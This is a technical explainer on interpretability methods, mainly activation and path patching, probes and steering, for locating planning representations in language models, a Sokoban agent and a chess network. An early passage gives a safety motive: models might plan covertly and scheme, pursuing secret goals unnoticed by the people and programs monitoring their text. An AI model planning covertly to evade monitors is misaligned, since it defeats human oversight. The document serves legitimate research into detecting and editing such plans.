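# Locating a plan inside a neural network before editing it: patching, causal scrubbing, interchange interventions and attribution graphs

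## What has to be found, and what would count as a plan

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from data. Programmers don't write its behaviour, so they can't read its code to find out what it will do next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a network, how it arrives at its outputs. Planning is one of its harder topics. Before a network writes a sentence or makes a move in a game, it may already represent where the sentence or game is heading, and that representation may guide the steps it takes to get there. Or it may produce a good next step each time without any such representation.

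Anyone who could find such a representation could try to change it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give a safety reason for wanting to: a model that plans without writing its plans down might scheme, meaning that it pursues secret goals, without the people and programs that monitor its text noticing. Editing the plan would be one remedy, but the editor has to know where the plan is. Methods for finding it include activation patching, path patching, attribution graphs, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing. They differ in how much computation they need and in what they assume, but nearly all of them involve altering a number inside the network while it runs and measuring how the output changes.

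### A couplet, and the machinery that writes it

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second. A fitting second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The task suits the study of planning because the last word has to rhyme with "fright" and the seven words before it have to lead up to it. Two different processes could produce this line. A model might write each word as it comes and select a rhyme only at the end, which Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, call improvisation. Or it might select "night" at the line break and then choose "dawn" and "end the" to fit. Because the text is the same in both cases, researchers have to look inside the model to tell which process produced it. Sion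 (2026), in *Before the Choice*, calls this problem behavioural underdetermination.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One of these tokens is added to the text, and the model runs again. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector at every token position, which is a list of several thousand numbers (5,376 in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google). A stack of layers (62 in that model) updates these vectors one layer after another. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and copies a mixture of their contents to the current position. The MLP transforms the vector at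 each position separately.

Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Its value after layer ℓ at position i, written h(ℓ, i), is the token's starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added there so far. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Information about "fright" can reach a later position only through attention heads, and they move it only forwards in the text, so a change at the line break can affect the second line but never the first.

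A site is any place an experimenter can intervene. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the choices, from the output of a whole layer, an attention block or an MLP down to a single neuron (one entry in a vector) or a subspace (one or more directions that cut across neurons). The whole residual vector at one position is easy to swap, but it carries rhyme, grammar and topic together. Single neurons are easy to enumerate, but they often respond to several unrelated concepts. A direction can match one concept more closely, but finding it requires training an extra tool, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. Both split activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any given input. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, Nainani and colleagues count 26 layers, 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, which makes about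 42 million possible tests for a single prompt (their paper prints 4.2 million, evidently a slip).

Two positions in the couplet stand out: the last word of the first line and the line break after it. The last word trivially contains information about "fright", because "fright" is the input there. The line break has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come through attention. Comparing the two positions across models is error-prone because the distance between them varies. Qwen3 and Llama-3, two other families of open models, treat the comma and the line break as one token, while Gemma-3 splits them, so the rhyme word is one token before the line break in Qwen3 and Llama-3 but two tokens before it in Gemma-3.

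The other main testing ground is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays a version with four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 grid. The agent is a convolutional recurrent network with three layers. Each layer has a memory, called the cell state, that holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. These numbers form 32 channels, each a map of the board with one value per square. Convolution updates a square's values largely from those of its neighbours, and the network runs three rounds of updating, or ticks, before each move. A site here is a square in a given layer at a given tick, together with one or more channels or a direction across them.

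### Information that is present and information that is used

The easiest way to look for a plan is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property. Ma and Rui used linear probes of the form softmax(Wh + b), where h is the residual vector at one site and W and b are learned parameters. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200, with each probe predicting the rhyming word the model would write about eight tokens later. At the line break, probes on the largest models did far better than probes on ordinary prose, which predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess from word frequencies. But accurate probes weren't enough to show that the plan was at the line break, because when Ma and Rui swapped the activations there, only one of their fourteen models, Gemma-3-27B, changed its rhymes much.

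A probe can succeed even when the model does not use the information being probed for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the usual reasons: the probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, later layers may never use the property, and a sufficiently flexible probe can exploit noise. Hanna and Ameisen add the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens because the sequence is so regular, but the model needs no plan to count in twos.

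Another difficulty is that a probe for the future may be computing the forecast itself from traces of the prompt, because everything inside a deterministic network follows from its input. Sion met this problem when testing whether a language model represents the route it does not choose in a small symbolic world. The preregistered probe failed, with a paired accuracy of 0.020 against 0.195 for a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice. A follow-up showed that when there are few candidates, a probe that identifies the chosen one can get the other by elimination. Sion then built matched pairs of worlds in which the candidates' own representations were bit-for-bit identical but the correct answer differed. A decoder that receives only those representations and the choice must give the same answer in both worlds, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50 per cent. Accuracy in the repaired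 test was 0.521, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.18). Sion claims neither that the model simulates the other route nor that it fails to represent it, and that caution seems right.

Other work also shows that a network can hold information without using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 73.9 per cent of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar gap in image models that count objects. In the final layer, the tokens that cover the objects carried a readable count but had no effect on the prediction. The reverse happened in the middle layers, where swapping such tokens flipped the prediction although probes recovered little from them. An investigator who searches only where probes succeed can therefore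 miss a site that affects the output.

An intervention asks a different question. In the notation of Mueller and colleagues, the indirect effect of a site z on some output measure m, for input x, is

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

The first term is the measure when z takes its natural value z₁. The second is the measure when the experimenter forces z to another value z₂ and lets the rest of the network run. For the couplet, x is the prompt ending in "fright", z could be the residual vector at the line break after layer 30, and m the probability that the second line rhymes with "fright". The replacement z₂ might be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a second prompt ending in "fear". If it comes from the second prompt, the "fright" run, which receives the replacement, is the base run and the "fear" run is the source run. A large indirect effect means that the output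 depends on what is at z, but it does not reveal what z contains. Not every intervention meets the two requirements that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. An intervention has to be complete, removing the whole of the target property, and selective, leaving unrelated information alone.

### Two working definitions

Hanna and Ameisen require a model to have an internal representation of a planned token or concept that meets two conditions. Forward planning means that the representation causes the model to produce that token more than one step later. Backward planning means that the same representation causes the model to produce a context that makes room for the token. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well hold an "Austin" representation already at the word "Texas", and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin"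 later, which would satisfy the first condition. But the next word would be "is" whatever the city, and a model can write "is" without knowing the capital. Unless the "Austin" representation also causes "is", the model has recalled a fact early and has not planned.

For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the right continuation is "an accountant". The article depends on a noun that the model has not yet written, so a representation of "accountant" that raises the probability of "an" does meet the second condition. This is planning over a very short distance. Meeting the same condition in the couplet requires much more, because a representation of "night" would have to help produce the words "dawn would end the".

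Nainani and colleagues turn a similar idea into a procedure. They count a feature as a planning feature if it points towards a future token in the vocabulary and if subtracting it at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the future token from the text. Detecting a change in the intermediate tokens is easier than judging whether they suit the future token, but the procedure accepts changes that have nothing to do with preparing for it. Read literally, the definition also excludes the "an accountant" example, since no token stands between "an" and "accountant". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, require less specific content. For them, a representation of some property of the later word, such as the rhyme family "-ight", is enough for forward planning. They report planning in open models from one billion parameters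 upwards, whereas Hanna and Ameisen, who test more strictly whether the altered line suits the new rhyme, find little backward planning in couplets at up to 14 billion. At least part of that disagreement comes from the different conditions the two groups set for planning.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by reward, the usual definition of planning requires an explicit world model that the agent consults before acting. The Sokoban agent studied by Bush and colleagues has no such model, so they define plans as sequences of potential future actions, and say that an agent plans if it forms these sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They leave open how the agent makes the predictions. They propose that the agent stores its plan as two labels for every square of the board. One is the direction from which the agent will next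 step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans is how these labels change. In some levels, the decoded route first follows an obvious path that turns out to be blocked, then switches to a longer one. This is the weakest of their three strands of evidence, because it relies on selected examples and on an observer's interpretation of them.

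The two definitions differ on whether a plan requires evaluating alternatives. A language model that selects "night" because it is the most common rhyme for "fright", without ever comparing it with "light", could meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition but would not meet that of Bush and colleagues. For editing, it is more useful to define a plan without requiring evaluation, as an internal representation of a future action or output that causes that action or output and also shapes the steps leading to it. Claiming that the network compared alternatives beforehand requires separate evidence.

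### Goals, world models and next moves

A goal is the end state that the steps serve. In Sokoban, the goal is four boxes on four targets, and a plan is a particular route for a particular box. Many plans can serve one goal, so the effect of an edit should show which of the two the experimenter has changed. The agent should still solve the level by another route if its plan has changed, but pursue a different end state if its goal has. Bush and colleagues counted an edit to the plan as successful only if the agent still solved the level by another route. For the couplet, the goal is roughly "finish on a rhyme" and the plan is "night". The literature does not always distinguish the two terms, and Maar and colleagues call the planned word the goal token.

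World models represent the current state of the world or how it changes. Transformers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello develop a representation of the current board, but, as Sion points out, that differs from representing the boards that would follow moves not yet made. Even a stored prediction of the future may be only a cached expectation. Psychologists therefore distinguish simulation, prediction, intention and planning. Finding a site that encodes what will probably happen is evidence only of prediction.

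The next action is easier to confuse with a plan, because every network that acts must represent it somewhere. Bush and colleagues tested whether their agent stores a list of moves, one for each of the next ten time steps. Probes with 10,240 parameters, given the whole cell state of a layer, predicted those moves only slightly better than probes given the raw board. Probes with 160 parameters, each restricted to one square, predicted the direction labels well. The agent seems to store directions tied to squares rather than a list of moves ordered by time. If Bush and colleagues had tested only for the list, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

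### What else could explain a promising site

Suppose an experimenter finds a site at the line break and suspects that it holds "night". Several more mundane explanations predict different results when the experimenter alters the site.

| What the site may hold or do | What an edit there should produce |
|---|---|
| A plan for "night" | The substituted word at the end, and earlier words that suit it |
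| The word to rhyme with | The same result as retyping the first line: any rhyme for the new word, with no preference between "night" and "light" |
| Information that no later component uses | No change, however well a probe reads it |
| Only the next token or move | An immediate change, with later changes only as a result of the altered text or position |
| A direct push on an output token | The same effect even with all other components frozen |
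| Nothing relevant; the edit merely disrupts | General damage, which a random edit of the same size would match |

In the couplet task, the most awkward alternative explanation to a plan is the input constraint. Moving an activation from a "fear" prompt into a "fright" prompt changes the word to be rhymed with, so the rhyme family should shift whether or not the model plans. A better test would keep the rhyme family the same and replace "night" with "light". This should change the last word and the preparation for it if the site holds the plan, but there is nothing to replace if the site holds only the sound of "fright". Nainani and colleagues guard against a related confusion by labelling a feature "can't say" when the supposed future token already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to the earlier occurrence.

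Ma and Rui describe a plausible way for unused information to arise. If heads at the line break attend strongly to "fright", information about its sound will accumulate there even if nothing downstream uses it.

The next-token explanation is harder to rule out than it looks, because a language model conditions on its own words. An edit that changes only the first word of the second line can change the words that follow, and "night" may disappear as a result. Holding the original earlier words fixed and checking whether the last word still changes would separate the two cases. It also helps to check when features take effect. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B finished its couplet with "a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found that the features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the final token, which they interpreted as improvisation.

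Direct promotion could explain "an accountant" if the vector for "accountant" happens to point partly toward "an" in the unembedding, which would raise the article's score with no intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the accountant features while freezing all the others. The effect on the article became much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must run through other features. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. That is hard to rule out for articles, but much less plausible for their parallel case, "there is 1 dog left", where the number determines the verb.

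Disruption is a more plausible explanation for a successful edit when few outcomes are possible. A damaged model is unlikely to produce one particular rhyme family by chance, and when Ma and Rui inserted zeros, or activations from a sentence about the weather, the target rhyme almost never appeared. But when Bush and colleagues tried to push their agent onto the longer of two paths, random vectors of matching size succeeded about three times in ten, though the rate varied widely between vectors. Vectors from trained probes succeeded at least nine times in ten. Without the random baseline, a modest success rate could have been mistaken for control of the plan. Scaling the trained vectors up too far reduced the success rate, which Bush and colleagues attribute to activations leaving the range that the network normally produces. Nainani and colleagues do not label a feature as planning if suppressing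 it reduces the text to nonsense.

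## Activation patching: finding the sites that matter

Activation patching measures a site's indirect effect by replacing its activation with the one from a source run, in which the same network processes a different input. If the output moves towards what the network produced in the source run, the site carries information that differs between the two inputs and affects the output. Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps the sites that matter for one behaviour.

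Replacing activations with ones from another real run is more informative than replacing them with zeros. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations on this prompt encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that a location comes next. Zeros would erase all of this information. Activations from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, and activations from the Italian version of the original prompt change only the language. The second prompt therefore determines which piece of information the experiment can trace.

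### From two prompts to one number

For the couplet, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a base prompt and a source prompt that differ in one respect. The base could be "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the source the same line ending in "fear".
2. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
3. Choose a site, such as the residual vector at the line break after layer 33.
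4. Run the model on the base prompt, overwrite the vector at that site with the stored one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
5. Measure how far the output has moved from the base answer towards the source answer.
6. Repeat for every other site of interest.

An experimenter can change a plan only by changing the text, so the two prompts differ in more than the plan. Two runs on identical text have identical activations at the line break, even if random sampling later leads one to "night" and the other to "light". Ma and Rui used five pairs of words with related meanings and different rhymes: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. Swapping the words in a pair keeps the subject of the line roughly constant, but it changes both the word that the second line has to rhyme with and any plan for its ending.

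Papers use "clean" and "corrupted" differently. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, insert activations from a clean source run into a corrupted base run. Ma and Rui use a clean base and a corrupted source, although both prompts are ordinary first lines.

For tasks with a one-word answer, Zhang and Nanda use the logit difference LD = logit(r) − logit(r′), where r is the right answer to the clean prompt and r′ the right answer to the corrupted one. The normalised effect of a patch is

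effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 4 higher than that of "Rome" in the clean run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and 2 lower in the corrupted run on "The Colosseum is in". If patching one MLP brings the difference to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has closed half of the gap between the two runs. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

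This formula needs an answer at the next token, but the planned rhyme comes at the end of the line. Ma and Rui therefore let the patched model write the whole line and used a pronouncing dictionary to measure the share of lines that rhymed with the source word. This share is easy to interpret, but estimating it takes many samples. With twenty lines, a patch that makes the new rhyme only slightly more likely is hard to detect.

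### How the choices change the map

Much of what is known about these choices comes from GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019 that are tiny by current standards. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the vectors. The other replaces the key words with similar ones of the same token length. In a search for the MLP layers that help GPT-2 XL recall facts, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement. An investigator who used only noise would have reported a sharply localised site that is barely visible with ordinary prompts.

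Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information. They tested this on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small has heads that attend to the right name and copy it. On intact prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When noise was added to the second "John", they divided their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Replacing that "John" with "Mary" preserved the attention pattern but swapped the names' roles. Restoring the heads that direct the copying then recovered the whole logit difference under word replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend word replacement wherever the tokens allow it.

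The results also depend on which word is replaced. Changing the second "John" missed most of the three copying heads, whereas changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique. The heads were present in both experiments, but the first change traced where the model works out which name is repeated, and the second traced where it handles the names themselves. Researchers looking for a plan should therefore try several kinds of prompt pair before concluding that a site is inactive.

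Probability is a poor measure for a first search. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and a head that works against the right answer went undetected. The logit difference has no such limit, but it can produce false positives. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the model will lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately distinguishes this damage from a real recovery.

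The last choice is whether to patch one layer or several together. On fact recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that joint patches of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers had peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may complete a computation together that none completes alone, or the joint patch may block corrupted information from re-entering between them. A joint patch is therefore evidence about the group of layers, not the one in the middle. The difference is smaller with whole residual vectors, because overwriting the vector after layer 33 already replaces everything that the first 33 layers wrote at that position. Later heads can still copy the base run's information from earlier positions, but patching all layers at once prevents that from affecting the patched position.

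### Why the two directions find different components

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the site is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show that the two tests can give different results. Components A and B feed a third component, C, which determines the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

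| How C combines A and B | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | B is still 0, so C stays 0: no effect | B is still 1, but C falls to 0: the behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | C rises to 1: the behaviour returns | B is still 1, so C stays 1: no effect |

The same holds for B. When components are patched one at a time, noising finds both A and B with an AND, but denoising misses them. With an OR, denoising finds both and noising misses them. Both directions find C.

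OR structures are common in language models because some heads act as backups. When an experimenter disables one head, another may partly replace its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so disabling an important head may reveal only 30 per cent of its normal contribution. If a model stored the same rhyme at the last word and at the line break, and either copy was enough, noising either position alone would make it look unimportant.

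Most automated searches for circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a behaviour, use only noising. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both noising and denoising on GPT-2 small and sorted the connections by which method had found them. Connections that only noising found should belong to ANDs, those that only denoising found should belong to ORs, and those that both found should contribute additively. They then removed one or two connections into the same component, and the damage matched the labels. Removing one OR connection did little, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. On the sentences about John and Mary, OR connections mostly came from heads with the same function and AND connections from heads with different functions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that additive connections get the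 wrong label if one method selects many more connections than the other.

Denoising can also restore an answer at one site without revealing the earlier components that site depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that turns the combination into "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its stored value already reflects the head's output and the words in the clean prompt. Likewise, a successful patch at the line break after layer 33 may find a point that the information passes through after being computed elsewhere.

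### The layer sweep in rhyming couplets

Ma and Rui first compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word of the second line. That word is one token closer to the rhyme, so a probe there should do at least as well if the line break holds only a general forecast of the text. In the largest model of each family, it did much worse. The gap, measured at the layer where it was widest, grew in Gemma-3 from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to eight billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero. Probes alone would therefore have led an investigator to look for a plan at the line break in Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and every Gemma-3 model up to 27B.

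They then patched the residual vector at one layer and one position at a time. They sampled 20 lines per site for each of the five prompt pairs, so sweeping the 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B at two positions took 12,400 lines. The prompts in their appendix also include the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which are the same in base and source.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme when done in the early layers, but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break had little effect in the early layers, began to work at about the same depth, and peaked at layer 33, where 63 per cent of the lines rhymed with the source word. A patch can work only after the information has reached the patched position and before later components have finished reading it. These results therefore suggest that the rhyme information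 moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui call this a handoff and trace most of it to five attention heads.

The 95 per cent interval around the peak is 0.48 to 0.78. It is wide because Ma and Rui treated the prompt pair as the unit of evidence. This was the right choice, since twenty lines from one pair resemble each other. Rates for individual pairs at layer 33 ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Five pairs are enough to show that the effect exists but not to estimate its size for couplets in general.

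The results from patching all layers at once make the models easy to compare. Each figure is the percentage of lines that rhymed with the source word, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 (77–91) | 67 (57–75) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 (83–94) | 0 (0–4) |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 (67–83) | 1 (0–5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 (66–82) | 2 (1–7) |

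The layer-by-layer results were similar for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, with high rates at the last word and rates near zero at the line break. Gemma-3-12B is an especially clear example of a model containing information that a probe can read but patching cannot use. The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because they treat all 100 lines as independent. Ma and Rui say that only Gemma-3-27B has an interval at the line break that excludes zero, but their table gives 7 per cent (3–14) there for three Qwen3 models. These may be accidental rhymes, because the smallest of the three, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a rate of 7 per cent at the line break and 1 per cent at the last word.

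A control at the line break would have shown whether general disruption explains the effect there, but Ma and Rui ran their controls with zeros and the weather sentence only at the last word. In those controls, the upper bound on the rate of the target rhyme was 17 per cent at any layer in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, whereas the real patch for "fright" and "fear" peaked at 90 and 96 per cent. General disruption therefore can't explain the results at the last word. The evidence against it at the line break is less direct. Patching the comma just before the line break in Gemma-3-27B had almost no effect, and an explanation based on disruption would also have to account for why the same operation fails in thirteen other models.

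Steering provides a further check. For each of ten rhyme families, Ma and Rui averaged the activations at a site over 100 first lines. They then subtracted one family's average from another's and added 1.5 times the difference during generation. At the line break, this redirected 85 to 95 per cent of lines in Gemma-3-27B between layers 30 and 40, but had no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Averaging over many lines should cancel most of what is specific to any one line and leave what the family has in common. The success in Gemma therefore suggests that a rhyme family is enough to redirect the line, but it isn't evidence of a plan for a particular word such as "night".

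Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme there in Gemma 2 9B, an earlier and smaller model than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 in which Ma and Rui found nothing. They could not do so in Llama 3.1 8B. Sparse autoencoder features were consistent with these results. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after the first line, where the model could plan the next rhyme. It is inactive on the line break after the second line, when the couplet is complete. The corresponding feature in Llama is active on the words but not on the line break.

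The failed patches are ambiguous because Ma and Rui counted only rhymes with the source word. Patching the line break would score near zero if the model takes the rhyme from the last word and ignores the line break. It would also score near zero if the model needs the two positions to agree, since patching only one would create a conflict without producing the new rhyme. Counting how often the original rhyme disappeared would help distinguish these cases. The strong effect of patching the last word alone makes the first explanation more likely for Qwen3 and Llama-3, though in an early layer that patch could also change what the line break later receives.

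### Patching squares in a chess network

The couplet experiments measure whether a site affects a later word. An earlier study of chess measured whether information about a later move affects the move the network makes now, which is closer to what backward planning requires. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They ran it without the engine's external search, so it had to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares, so a site is a square in a given layer.

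In one of the chess puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black captures it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Each player's turn counts as a separate move, so the first move's target square is g6 and the third move's is h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move that follows, activations on h4 should affect the choice even though no piece moves there until the third move.

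A random change to the board would alter the network's choice for uninteresting reasons, such as a pawn that now attacks g6. Jenner and colleagues filtered out such changes using a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters against Leela's 109 million. They first used it to select the puzzles. From 900,000, they kept the 22,500 in which the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, Leela gave each at least 50 per cent, and the opponent's reply was easy to predict.

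For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept an altered board if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10 per cent while the weak network's log odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They discarded boards that made the position much better for the player, because a new winning move could then displace the old one. From the rest, they chose the board that changed the weak network's preferences least. The difference between the original and altered boards should therefore be one that a strong player notices and a weak player overlooks. The same method could be used to build prompt pairs for other tasks, provided that a weaker model for the task exists.

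Jenner and colleagues used the original board as the base and the altered board as the source, so the experiment tested necessity. They measured how much the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), fell when they patched one square in one layer. In the early layers, the altered square mattered most because the inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the first move's target square mattered most because the network computes a move's score from its starting and target squares. In the layers between, the third move's target square became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, while patching the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

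Lowering the log odds by 1.88 multiplies the odds by e^−1.88, or about 0.15. A move's probability then drops from 50 per cent to 13, from 90 per cent to 58, or from 99 per cent to only 94. Lowering the log odds by 0.55 takes 50 per cent to 37. The average patch on the third move's square can therefore overturn a close decision but not a confident one.

The puzzles are not typical chess positions. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the first move's target square, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent before the filtering. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The reply's target square was not comparably important even when it differed from the first move's, and Jenner and colleagues don't know why. They followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

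Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same method to longer sequences, again counting each player's turn as a move. The fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely. It was strong when the player moved a piece on the third move, the opponent captured that piece on the fourth, and the fifth move went to a different square. It almost disappeared when the fourth and fifth moves landed on the same new square. The third move showed the same pattern, so the network may use one mechanism at several distances. The seventh move had a small effect, and Cruz places that move near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

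Patching never revealed a direct role for a separate square belonging to the opponent's second or fourth move, although probes could read those squares accurately. Single-site patching can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The network may contain information about the replies without using it, or it may spread that information's influence over several sites, so that patching one of them changes little.

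Cruz also tested whether Leela considers alternative lines. He selected 609 puzzles from about four million. Among other conditions, Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and each move had to lead to its own predictable continuation. Patching the square of the third move in one continuation often raised the odds of the first move in the other. A network that had settled on a single line early would not be expected to respond this way, so the result is some evidence that Leela considers alternatives. The effects were small and varied between puzzle types, and Cruz says he cannot determine whether the network is truly planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

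### What a positive patch establishes

A positive patch with good controls shows that, on the inputs tested, the output depends on information at the site that differs between base and source. This rules out the possibility that the information is present but unused, which no probe can do. In Gemma-3-27B, the two curves together make a stronger case than the peak alone. Patching the last word mostly stops working beyond layer 30. It should keep working if later words normally take the rhyme from the last word and respond to the line break only when a foreign vector is patched in there. Ma and Rui still leave this possibility open and suggest causal scrubbing as one way to settle it.

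The content of the site is much less certain. None of the five couplet pairs rules out the possibility that the site holds only the word to rhyme with. A source line that also ended in "fright", but whose subject led the model to "light" instead of "night", would test this. Similarly, the altered chess board may leave h4 guarded, and a patch there could carry only that fact about the current position, without representing a rook that arrives later. Jenner and colleagues partly answer this with a probe that predicts the third move's target square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. But the probe and the patch's effect could depend on different information at the same square.

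The experiments also differ in what they show about preparation. In chess, patching the square of a later move affects the present move, which is the direction of influence that backward planning requires. In the couplets, Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme. One patched line, "and hoped that someone would appear", leads up to its last word well enough, but they did not test whether the intermediate words generally prepare for the new ending. The first three words were fixed, so the patch can't have worked by changing them, but it could have changed the fourth word, with the rest of the line following from that.

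These experiments swap whole residual vectors, so every later component that reads from the position receives everything in the swapped-in vector, not only the rhyme. To make a smaller edit, the investigator has to find which components write the rhyme to the line break and which read it there.

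## Path patching: tracing how the plan arrives and where it is read

The line break may matter only because information about the rhyme passes through it on the way from "fright" to the end of the second line. Path patching traces such routes by changing only the signal that travels from one component to another, then measuring how much the output changes.

### Direct and indirect effects

A component can influence the output in two ways. It can add something to the residual stream that the unembedding turns straight into a higher score for a token, or it can supply information that later components use. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two. Let z₁ be the natural value of a site and z₂ its replacement. Let C₁ be the natural values of all the other components, and C₂ the values they take once z₂ is in place. For an output measure m and an input x,

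total effect = m(x | do(z = z₂)) − m(x)

direct effect = m(x | do(z = z₂, C = C₁)) − m(x)

indirect effect = m(x | do(z = z₁, C = C₂)) − m(x).

The total effect is the change in output when a change to the site spreads through the whole network, as in activation patching. The direct effect is the change in output when every other component keeps its natural value, so only the site's own contribution differs. The indirect effect is the change in output when the site keeps its natural value but the other components respond as if it had changed. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for what this report calls the total effect, with the sign reversed, because they treat the site as a stage between the input and the output.

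Because only attention heads carry information between positions, a component can directly affect only the prediction at its own position. The rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break, so anything at the line break can affect it only indirectly, through later heads that read from that position.

### Senders, receivers and frozen heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name in the sentences about John and Mary. A path runs from one attention head, the sender, to one or more receivers. A receiver can be the final residual vector or one of the inputs to a later head. A head has three kinds of input: queries, keys and values. The query is computed at the current position and the keys at the positions the head can attend to, and together they determine the attention weights.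 The values supply the content the head copies.

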